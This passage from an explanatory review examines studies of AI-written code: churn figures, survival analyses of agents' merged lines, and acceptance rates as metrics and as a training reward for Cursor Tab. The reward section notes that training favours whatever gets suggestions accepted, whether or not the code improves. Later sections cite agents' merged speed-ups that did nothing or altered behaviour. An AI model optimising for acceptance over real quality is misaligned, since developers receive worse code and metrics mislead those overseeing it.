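That study also explains why low churn doesn't guarantee accuracy. Tests caught Claude's obvious mistakes before they reached a commit, so those mistakes never appeared in the project's history. Conversely, committing more often can raise measured churn without changing the final code. If someone writes a function in the morning and improves it in the afternoon, one commit at the end of the day records no churn, but a commit after each step may record several churned lines. GitClear's 2025 report found that the time between commits was shrinking, which may explain some of the increase in churn.

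Churn figures also depend on how churn is measured. Developers often replace automatically generated files whole, which changes every line, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. GitClear excludes these files, but other companies may not. The same paper cites research in which switching the method of comparing two versions of a file changed the churn figures for 1.7% to 8.2% of commits.

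The same paper does cite earlier work in which churn, measured relative to the size of the code, predicted how many defects the code contained. High churn is a good reason to inspect code, but a poor basis for concluding that an AI wrote it badly, particularly when comparing people who do different kinds of work.

### Projects before and after adopting AI

Xiao and colleagues tested the churn claim. They searched 14,785 open-source repositories for comments, documents and commit messages in which developers said they had used ChatGPT or Copilot. They then used GitClear's two-week limit to compare churn in 151 projects during the 360 days before and after the first such mention.

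Churn decreased significantly in 87 projects, increased significantly in 33 and showed no clear change in 31. Churn often changes gradually as a project ages, so the researchers also looked for a break in each project's trend around the first mention. Only 30 of the 149 projects with enough data had a significant result, split evenly between upward and downward trends. Among projects that used AI to generate code or tests, nine showed an increase and six showed a decrease.

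These results make a large, universal rise in churn unlikely in this sample, but they don't refute GitClear's figures. Developers may have used AI for months before anyone mentioned it, which would blur the comparison, and the study had no control group of projects without AI. The study and GitClear also calculate churn differently. The study's average churn per commit fell from 0.68 to 0.50, where 1 means developers changed every line again, while GitClear's rates are equivalent to about 0.05.

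*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger comparison. It studied 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, dating each adoption from the first commit containing Cursor's configuration files. It compared them with 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had similar activity, numbers of contributors and patterns of development over the previous six months.

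The study used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project has 100 code-quality warnings before it adopts Cursor and 150 afterwards, while a similar project without Cursor goes from 100 to 115. Warnings rose by 50% in the first project, but some of that increase would probably have happened anyway. Comparing 150 with 115 gives an estimated effect of about 30%. The method works only if warnings would have grown at a similar rate in both projects without Cursor.

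Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. The decline in quality lasted longer. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. He and colleagues also found that a build-up of warnings and complexity slowed later development, which may explain why the gain in speed didn't last.

This design addresses several objections to GitClear's reports. It has a control group, and each project has its own adoption date, so a change that affected the whole industry at once should appear in both groups. Also, the researchers are academics who don't sell a measurement product.

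The increases are in each project's totals, and a project with more code usually has more warnings even if the quality of each line hasn't changed. He et al. partly addressed this by accounting for how fast each project was developing, and complexity still increased. They also tracked the share of duplicated lines, but the harms they highlight are in warnings and complexity. Their findings support GitClear's general concern about maintainability but don't confirm its churn figures, because they didn't measure churn.

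Another weakness is that a configuration file shows only that someone set up Cursor, not how much of the code it wrote. Projects in the control group may have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used. A team might also adopt Cursor just as it begins a major new feature, which would add code and complexity anyway. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors. The projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, and later models may behave differently.

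### Failures after release

If accepted code has become worse, it might also cause more failures once people are using it. Harding and Kloster predicted this in January 2024, expecting that year's survey by DORA, a Google research programme on how companies release software, to find that more changes led to failures.

DORA's 2024 survey of over 39,000 professionals associated a 25% increase in AI use with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to LeadDev. Stability means how reliably teams release changes without causing failures. Maric reports that the survey also linked AI use with 1.5% lower throughput, or how much teams deliver. The 2025 survey again associated AI use with instability (an estimated effect of 0.1), and also with greater individual effectiveness (0.17), according to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*.

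These are correlations between survey answers. Teams under pressure may both adopt AI faster and release less carefully. Releases can also become less stable without the code getting worse, because a team that writes code faster may put more of it into each release, giving each one more chances to fail. DORA concluded in 2025 that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that good engineering practices offer some protection.

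Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) disputes that conclusion. Faros, which sells software for monitoring engineering work, used records from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Churn, by Faros's definition | 861% higher |
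| Incidents per pull request | 242.7% higher |
| Incidents per month | 57.9% higher |
| Bugs per developer | 54% higher |
| Bugs per pull request | 28.7% higher |
| Average size of a pull request | 51.3% higher |
| Pull requests merged without any review | 31.3% higher |

According to Faros, teams with strong engineering practices had the same problems as the others. It argues that developers report being more productive in surveys because they don't see the failures that follow. Faros's records don't rely on memory or opinion, but they don't establish that AI caused the problems, because Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low. Anything else that changed over those two years could have contributed.

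The 861% rise in churn that Faros reports isn't comparable with GitClear's figures. Faros divides the lines a team deletes in a quarter by the lines it adds. If a team adds 1,000 lines, deleting 480 instead of 50 raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.48, an increase about as large as the one reported. Faros counts deleted lines whether they were last week's mistakes or part of a ten-year-old system that the team has replaced, while GitClear counts only the first kind as churn.

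Faros acknowledges this and offers three explanations that fit its data equally well. Developers may be replacing AI code that proved inadequate, retiring old systems that were previously too expensive to replace, or returning sooner to improve code they never liked. GitClear's July 2026 finding that developers change old code much less often counts against the second explanation, though the two companies studied different teams.

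GitClear's data also shows no comparable jump in deletions. Its October 2025 slides imply about 49 deleted lines for every 100 added in both 2022 and 2025. This is only a rough check because GitClear counts moved and updated lines separately, but a ninefold increase across the industry would be hard to miss.

Other figures in the Faros report are hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by 58%, which implies that the number of pull requests fell by more than half. Yet each developer merged 16.2% more of them. The averages probably cover different sets of teams, and a few teams that started with almost no incidents could produce very large percentage increases. The rise in monthly incidents is easier to interpret than the claim that each merged change became three times as risky.

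Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, but the average pull request grew by 51.3%. This suggests about 15% fewer bugs per changed line, though averages across teams don't divide exactly. Faros plans to investigate whether larger pull requests account for most of the decline in quality. If they do, AI may be increasing failures mainly by leading people to merge more code at once.

The report also leaves out any measure that lacked a statistically significant correlation with AI use. Any aspect of quality that AI didn't affect would therefore be missing, which makes AI's overall effect look larger.

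Faros also found that the acceptance rate for AI-generated code had risen to 60%, from 20% in its previous report on a different set of teams. It attributes much of the rise to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code running as agents, which apply changes directly to files. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers were more satisfied with the code.

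## What happens to merged code over the following months

Churn figures for a whole codebase don't show whether an AI wrote the lines that developers later rewrite. In 2026, several research teams followed the code that agents and people added to open-source projects, in some cases tracking every line for months after the merge. Most found that agents' code lasts about as long as human code, but the teams disagree about whether it needs more bug fixes.

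### How survival analysis works

The simplest measure of how long merged code lasts, the share of lines still unchanged when a study ends, can mislead because a line merged a month before the end has had little time to change. A group with many recent lines will look durable whatever its quality.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live, deals with this problem. A line's lifetime starts on the day it is merged and ends when a later commit changes or deletes it. A line that is still unchanged when the study ends is *censored*, meaning researchers know only that it lasted at least that long.

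Suppose a study follows ten lines of code. One changes 10 days after its merge and another after 30 days. Four were merged only 60 days before the study ended and are still unchanged. Of the remaining four, one changes on day 100 and three stay unchanged until the end.

| Days since merge | Unchanged lines still under observation | Lines that change | Estimated share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
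| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 30 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |

The four recent lines count on days 10 and 30, but not on day 100, because nobody has watched them for that long. Treating them as permanent survivors would give 70% instead of 60%, and leaving them out altogether would give 50%. In general, the estimated share still unchanged at time t is:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every time i, up to t, at which a line changes

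Here nᵢ is the number of unchanged lines under observation just before that time, and dᵢ is the number that change. Plotting S(t) against time gives the survival curve.

Researchers usually compare two groups with a hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 0.83 means that if 100 of every 100,000 still-unchanged human-written lines change on a given day, 83 of every 100,000 still-unchanged agent-written lines change. The ratio applies to the daily rate, not to the final totals. If 34.5% of human-written lines had changed by the end and the ratio had stayed at 0.83, about 30% of agent-written lines would have changed.

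Projects also differ in how often they rewrite code. An agent popular with startups that rewrite code often would seem to write short-lived code, even if human-written code there was replaced just as quickly. The better studies therefore compare an agent's lines only with human lines in the same project.

### Whether agents' code is disposable

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the "disposable code hypothesis" that projects merge agents' code quickly but soon rewrite or delete it, a worry prompted by GitClear's churn figures. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects, all from the AIDev dataset, until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months. They excluded third-party and automatically generated files.

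They separated Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer, from four agents whose tasks a developer usually starts and reviews (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code):

| Author of the code | Hazard ratio against human code in the same project | 95% confidence interval | Changed within 14 days | Changed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.93 | | 28.0% |
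| Human-supervised agents | 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.87 | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin | 0.95 | 0.82 to 1.11 | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| Humans | | | 9.6% | 34.5% |

Across all projects combined, a higher percentage of Devin's lines than human lines changed, but Devin's hazard ratio is slightly below 1. The hazard ratio compares code within each project and adjusts for pull request size.

The 14-day figures are relevant to churn because GitClear also uses a two-week limit. In that time, slightly fewer of the supervised agents' lines changed than human lines, and slightly more of Devin's did. Within projects, the hazard ratio for all agents over the first two weeks was 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23), so there was no sign that agents' code churned faster. The ratio was 0.65 after day 90, a gap that a two-week churn figure would have missed.

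The evidence that agents' code lasts *longer* is much weaker than the evidence that it isn't disposable. One reason is that the result depends on how the code is weighted. Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request the same weight, whatever its size, to stop a few enormous changes from deciding the result. When every line counted equally instead, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

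The supervised agents' pull requests were also merged later, with a median date of 18 June 2025, compared with 9 April for human ones. The months after merging therefore fall in different parts of the year, when projects may have been more or less active. Comparing the supervised agents only with human code from the same project and month gave a ratio of 0.96 (0.74 to 1.24), though few months had both kinds of code.

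Copilot and Codex also supplied 980 of the 1,055 supervised pull requests. The estimates for Cursor and Claude Code were above 1 (1.81 and 1.66), but they are based on 44 and 31 pull requests and are too uncertain to interpret. The favourable result therefore applies mostly to Copilot and Codex as they were in mid-2025.

### Why people change the code

A project can change agents' code for worse reasons than it changes human code, even if it doesn't do so more often. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) examined this in 182 open-source projects that regularly used agents. It tracked every line added between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the purpose of each commit that later changed any of those lines.

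At the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change. Survival analysis within each project gave a hazard ratio of 1.11, which was not significantly different from 1. Xia and Miller counted every line equally. The comparable figure from Rahman and colleagues, 0.91, is well inside Xia and Miller's confidence interval, so the two studies don't really conflict on the overall rate of change.

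They did find differences in bug fixes and security warnings:

| Measure | Agents' code relative to human code | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Hazard ratios for merged lines* | | |
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Corrective maintenance | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fixes only | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fixes only | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| *New scanner findings per changed line* | | |
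| Security findings in source code | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| High-severity findings in source code | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |
| Known flaws in libraries | 1.10 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| High-severity flaws in libraries | 1.15 | 1.08 to 1.23 |

Bug fixes changed agents' code at about one and a half times the rate of human code, though both rates were low. Within 180 days of a merge, they had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The total rate of change was still similar, partly because formatting, release and build-setting changes affected agents' lines less often.

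Agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to lines that agents had written, and people made the rest.

In Xia and Miller's scans, Semgrep flagged new high-severity problems in agents' code at 1.51 times the human rate, though these warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. *Not All Agents Are Equal* used its own checks and found that the odds of agents' code containing a suspicious security pattern were 0.63 times those for human code, mainly because agents' code had fewer hard-coded passwords and similar well-known mistakes. Semgrep's rules cover many other problems, so both findings could be right.

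### Projects that merge without review

Xia and Miller also estimated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects, then looked for characteristics of projects where agents' code changed unusually soon. The only significant one was the share of pull requests merged without code review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that share was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. If that trend held across the full range, a project that reviewed no pull requests would have a hazard ratio 1.75 times that of a project that reviewed all of them.

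The interval for the 1.75 runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so the true relationship could be negligible. The six characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The outcome was also any change to a line, not just a bug fix. Xia and Miller write that weak testing pointed in the same direction, but their table of results has the opposite sign, with agents' code changing sooner, relative to human code, where more of the changed files were tests. (That result wasn't significant either.)

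The link with review is still plausible. If it is real, a merge is better evidence of good code in a project that reviews changes than in one that doesn't.

Another analysis followed the projects month by month. When the agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher (5% to 12%). Commits written by people followed the same pattern. Agents may have created the extra repair work, but a project may also adopt agents and fix more bugs as it grows.

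### Other ways of following merged code

Four more studies from 2026 each counted something different. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 112,000 pull requests and checked the merged code over the next three weeks. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed whole files that agents had created. *Not All Agents Are Equal* counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one. The table draws on summaries of their results by Rahman and colleagues:

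| Study | Period after the merge | Result for agents' code |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | 3 days to 3 weeks | For all five agents, commits less often kept every added line than human commits did, though the differences were small |
| *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* | 6 months | Later changes mostly added features, while changes to human files mostly fixed bugs; people made about 83% of the changes to agents' files |
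| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | 90 days | Fewer later commits than human code for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor; about the same for Codex and Devin |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | 30 days | 3.68% of pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones; the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes |

The measure Popescu and colleagues used makes large changes look less durable, so their result is weaker evidence for disposable code than it seems. The median Claude Code pull request changed 376 lines, compared with about 60 for a human one. If every line had the same independent 1% chance of changing, about 55% of the 60-line changes would stay completely intact, but only 2% of the 376-line ones. The distortion is smaller in practice because lines often change together, and it can't explain the result for Codex, whose pull requests were about as small as human ones.

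The choice of projects may explain more. In that sample, 75.3% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no GitHub stars, compared with 40.5% of human pull requests. Many such repositories are probably new or personal projects, where code tends to change quickly whoever wrote it. The median merged Codex pull request was open for half a minute, so any careful checking must have happened before it was opened.

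*Who Finishes the Job?* has the best measure of faults because it confirmed that the later changes were fixes and compared pull requests within the same projects. It supports Xia and Miller's conclusion that agents' code needs more repairs. But more than 96% of agents' pull requests had no confirmed fix within a month, and a fault that nobody found in that time wouldn't count.

The study of whole files seems to contradict this, but only weakly. It found that bug fixes were the most common change to human files but not to agents' files. This compares the mix of changes, not the number of fixes, and a file can receive many fixes while people add even more features to it.

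The figures on who does the maintenance also look inconsistent because they have different denominators. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code. When an agent changed the code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. So an agent can make most of the confirmed fixes to its own work while people do most of the maintenance overall.

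### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the method. They reanalysed the lines from *Will It Survive?* in 88 ways, 44 for the supervised agents and 44 for Devin. They varied how they tracked lines, which files they included, what counted as a change, and whether they compared code within projects or across them. They also varied whether each line, each block of lines or each pull request counted once.

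For the supervised agents, 24 analyses found that the code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no clear difference and one found that it changed sooner. For Devin, one analysis found that the code lasted longer, 40 found no clear difference and three found that it changed sooner.

Those counts depend on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. If one commit reformats a file and changes 1,000 lines, a standard calculation treats this as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence that the code was short-lived, although it was one decision. The usual remedy is to *cluster* the lines, which accounts for the fact that lines from the same pull request or project tend to change together.

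Here are the verdicts on Devin from the 22 analyses that compared code across projects:

| How uncertainty was calculated | Devin's code lasts longer | No clear difference | Devin's code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything treated as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Clustered by pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Clustered by project | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Most of the analyses are unfavorable to Devin's code when all observations are treated as independent, but hardly any are when observations are clustered by project, which Rahman and colleagues consider the right method. When they randomly shuffled the "Devin" and "human" labels, they often got at least three "sooner" results by chance.

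In one of the line-by-line comparisons, the hazard ratio for Devin was 0.90. Treating lines as independent gave a confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91, but clustering by project gave one of 0.43 to 1.89.

The same hazard ratio also depended heavily on one pull request, which added 36,537 lines, or 42% of Devin's code in the study. Fewer than 5% of those lines changed. Without that pull request, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.42, although that wasn't significant either. The ratio was 1.19 when each pull request was counted once and 1.56 when each block of consecutive lines was counted once.

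Which files a study includes can matter just as much. When Rahman and colleagues put third-party and generated files back in, the line-by-line ratios across projects fell to about 0.38 for the supervised agents and 0.39 for Devin, which made agents' code look far more durable than human code. This happened because 96% of the restored lines came from human pull requests, and projects often replace third-party and generated files whole.

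Comparing code within projects removes some of these distortions, and none of the 22 within-project analyses found a clear difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects contained both, and the line-by-line comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third of the human rate or more than three times it. The lack of a clear difference is therefore very weak evidence that the two are similar.

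The result for the supervised agents is more robust. Of their 44 estimates, 42 were below 1, and the number showing significantly longer code survival was higher than shuffled labels would produce. But in separate analyses of each agent, only Copilot's result was clear, at 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95).

Even a sound average may not describe a particular project. In one project, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of the human-written lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the agents had written only 30 lines there.

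### What counts as a bug fix

The corrective-maintenance result also depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each commit. Many use keyword rules, which look for words such as "fix" in the commit message, but these can badly misclassify commits. One commit in the study, with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The keyword rules counted it as corrective, but two of three language models classed it as an improvement to working code.

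Rahman and colleagues checked the language models and the keyword rules against 618 commits that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the language models scored about 0.7 and the keyword rules scored 0.38. Two people labelling the same commits agreed at 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person would.

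They then repeated Xia and Miller's corrective-maintenance analysis on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 (fewer repairs to agents' code) when they applied keyword rules first, and 1.37 (more repairs) when they used the language models' labels. Neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.14).

This doesn't refute Xia and Miller's result. Their classifier used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and it scored 0.94 against 100 hand-labelled commits, far better than the simpler keyword rules. The 1.37 from the more reliable labels is close to their 1.49. But their result needs confirmation, because their interval only just excluded 1 and the effect can change direction depending on the labels.

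Counting commits instead of lines gives a more reassuring result. After correcting for the language models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that bug fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed each group's code, whether supervised agents, Devin or people wrote it. The two counts can differ because one fix may change a single line or several hundred.

In the hand-labelled commits alone, fixes made up 28.1% of changes to the supervised agents' code and 21.1% of changes to human code. The language models' labels showed a similar gap in those commits but none in the thousands not labelled by hand, so the gap was probably due to which commits happened to be sampled.

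Agents' code from 2025 and early 2026 probably needed somewhat more repairs than human code. Xia and Miller found this, and so did *Who Finishes the Job?* with different measures. The size of the gap is uncertain, and most merged lines, whether written by agents or humans, received no fix during the studies.

### Why a line stays unchanged

A line of code can last for months because it works and people rely on it every day. It can also last because the program rarely or never runs it. Code for handling 29 February, merged in March 2025, could remain unchanged until 2028 whether or not it was correct. Or the line may run constantly and contain a flaw that nobody has looked for, like the SQL injection vulnerability in the `find_user` function.

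There is some evidence that whether a line is kept depends heavily on which file it is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change after the merge. Given one file that later changed and one that didn't, a model that used the words in the code picked out the changed file about 70% of the time. A simpler model that used only the file's size and number of recent changes was right 78% of the time. Files that had been changing often tended to keep changing, largely regardless of what an agent had just added.

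The choice of files helps to explain the supervised agents' good results. Test files made up 35.6% of the agents' lines, compared with 24.1% of human lines, and lines in test files tend to last longer. Adjusting for test files and each file's history raised the overall hazard ratio for agents from 0.83 to 0.88, so the choice of files accounted for roughly a quarter of their apparent advantage.

Projects sometimes merge agents' code without properly examining it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up programs. Nine of them produced no significant improvement or made the program slower. Nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests never reached. Only about one in nine of the agents' performance fixes came with a test of the performance problem it was meant to solve. An ineffective speed-up can stay in a project for years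 because failing to make a program faster doesn't break anything.

Xia and Miller's security results may be another example. Agents' code clearly had more high-severity warnings, but not clearly more security fixes. Perhaps most of the warnings were harmless. The flaws may also have been real but not yet fixed, in which case the vulnerable lines would have counted as surviving code.

As with churn, a changed line wasn't necessarily faulty. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about three quarters of the commits that changed existing code were not bug fixes, and 18.8% of the edits to a line's content altered only whitespace. Devin typically returned to its own code within three days. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 continued the original work or began the next in a series of similar tasks.

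A project's history alone can't show whether a surviving line is good, unused or unexamined. Usage logs could show whether the line ever runs, and test records could show whether anything checks it. It would also help to know whether someone had edited the surrounding function and left the line alone, since that person at least had a reason to read it. None of the studies here combined retention with such evidence. A company that used retention alone as a reward would give all three kinds of code the same credit.

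## How companies train code models on acceptance

Companies update some code models every few weeks, or every few hours, so data on whether code is retained over months arrives too late to guide the updates. Companies know within seconds whether a user accepts a suggestion, and they use this to decide which suggestions to show and to compare models on real users. At least one has also used acceptance as the reward in training.

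### Why acceptance became the standard measure

Acceptance data takes almost no effort to collect. During four weeks of ordinary work, the average respondent in the Copilot study by Ziegler and colleagues saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Cursor's completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. By comparison, the largest of the security experiments produced 138 working programs for researchers to score.

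Acceptance also correlated more strongly with perceived productivity than the alternatives did, though its correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.06, and the share unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation. By then, the average user had edited or deleted more than half of their accepted suggestions.

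This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, whose explanation is that a rough template can help a developer more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's own summary of the research likewise reported that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point.

Customers also use acceptance rates. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zoominfo's developers, who number more than 400, accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of its suggested lines. If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about 60% as long as all those shown.

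Ziegler and colleagues recommended using acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, but not as the only criterion of quality. They pointed out that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would probably not be more productive.

### Hiding suggestions that developers would reject

A completion tool can raise its acceptance rate without improving its code by showing fewer bad suggestions. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar examined Copilot's software and found a small statistical model that scored each chance to make a suggestion. The model used 11 features, including the programming language, the characters before the cursor and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the score probably estimated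 how likely the developer was to accept the suggestion.

JetBrains, which makes code editors, tested a similar filter on live users and reported the results in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*:

| Change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Share of suggestions explicitly cancelled | −36.7% | −15.5% | −35.0% |
| Share of all code that came from completions | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% |

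The rise in acceptance was statistically significant for all three languages. The fall in the share of code that came from completions was not significant for any of them, but the trials had only 157 to 278 users each. A fall would be expected, because a filter that hides some suggestions will hide a few that the developer would have accepted.

A filter also removes the data needed to improve it, because users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see. To collect unbiased data for a new filter, JetBrains has to switch off the old one, which makes the product noticeably worse for the users involved. As a result, JetBrains has much less data for training filters than it would like.

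### What predicts acceptance

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* examined about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. The researchers built a predictor that was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the company's existing filter. Developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten, so always predicting a rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where always predicting a rejection would be right half the time, the new predictor was right 92.2% of the time.

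Eleven of its 12 inputs are averages or totals from the recent history of the developer or the project, such as how often the developer had accepted suggestions, and the other is the editor version. None describes the suggestion itself. Accuracy on the balanced test set fell to 82.6% without the editor version and to 88.3% without the developer's past acceptance rate.

The researchers measured some properties of each suggestion, including its length and its similarity to the code before it. None differed meaningfully between accepted and rejected suggestions. These measures are crude, and the researchers believe the most important factor is whether the suggestion matches what the developer intended, which the logs don't record. A developer's high past acceptance rate may also mean that the tool suits their work, rather than that they accept anything.

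The importance of the editor version is harder to interpret. The company says acceptance was higher in older versions because software libraries had changed since the model's training data was collected. With only 12 projects, the version could also be a proxy for particular teams or periods.

Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance also varied with users' habits. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends, but the day itself made little difference once the researchers accounted for who was coding and whether they usually coded at that time.

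Much of the acceptance signal therefore reflects the developer and the setting. A company can average out much of this effect by randomly assigning users to the two models it is comparing. The effect matters more when a model is trained to decide whom to show suggestions to, because almost any suggestion will look worthwhile for a developer who accepts nearly everything.

### Comparing models in live tests

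Companies make these comparisons with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new model while others keep the old one. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code as well as additions. It tests the most promising ones on a small share of users and tracks how often developers see, accept and hide the suggestions before deciding which model to release.

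The last column below multiplies the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate, which gives the approximate change in the number of accepted suggestions:

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

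Only the April model increased the number of suggestions that developers wanted. The May and November models raised the acceptance rate mainly by showing suggestions less often. Developers had complained about the number of suggestions, so this probably improved the product. But the rise in these two models' acceptance rates is weak evidence that the suggested code got better.

If candidate models differ in some habit that attracts acceptances, repeatedly choosing between them in this way will favour that habit, even if acceptance plays no part in their training. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 and rejected all of them before the November model passed.

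Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, an article for the rival assistant Codeium, accuses other vendors of making their acceptance rates look good by offering fewer or shorter suggestions. About a third of the opportunities for a suggestion come in the middle of a line, where acceptance is lower, and the article says that competitors offered nothing there. It proposes a different measure:

characters per opportunity = share of opportunities attempted × share of attempts shown in time × acceptance rate × average characters per accepted suggestion

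The original splits the last term into tokens (the units of text a model produces) and characters per token. Codeium once tested a 60% larger model that raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points. The model was also slower, so developers had often moved on before a suggestion appeared, which more than cancelled out the gain.

Codeium expected to win on this measure, so it had an obvious interest in it. Its claim that nobody can game the measure is too strong, because a tool could score higher by making each suggestion longer than it needs to be.

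A code completion model can have a lower acceptance rate than another and still contribute more code. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for JetBrains' small completion model, which runs on the developer's computer, and its larger cloud model. For Go code, acceptance was 42% with the small model and 38% with the large one, but the share of code written with completion was 37% with the small model and 46% with the large one. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the two models' users may have differed too.

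### Cursor Tab's reward

Cursor went further and trained Tab directly on acceptance, using reinforcement learning. In this method, each of a model's outputs earns a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The product's name changed from Cursor to Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward. Suppose that Tab should show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The rewards are:

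- 0.75 if the developer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the developer rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

Let p be the chance that the developer accepts. Showing the suggestion then earns 0.75 with probability p and −0.25 with probability 1 − p, so the average reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, where p is its chance of being accepted, so it is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance has an average reward of −0.15, so showing nothing is better. One with a 60% chance has an average reward of 0.35. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the average p − t.

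The reward also affects which suggestion Tab makes. If one version of a function has a 40% chance of acceptance and another has a 60% chance, both are worth showing, but the second has more than twice the expected reward (0.35 against 0.15). Training therefore favours whatever makes developers more likely to accept a suggestion, whether or not it improves the code.

Cursor adjusts the model with a *policy gradient*. The policy is the model's set of probabilities for what to do in each situation. The model tries different actions at random according to those probabilities, and training makes an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. In symbols:

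change in the model's weights ∝ average of R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation (the developer's code), a is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to adjust the weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the action more likely. A negative R reverses the direction.

Suppose that Tab meets the same situation 100 times. It shows suggestion A 50 times, suggestion B 30 times and nothing 20 times:

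| Action | Times chosen | Accepted | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show A | 50 | 10 | 10 × 0.75 − 40 × 0.25 = −2.5 |
| Show B | 30 | 15 | 15 × 0.75 − 15 × 0.25 = 7.5 |
| Show nothing | 20 | | 0 |

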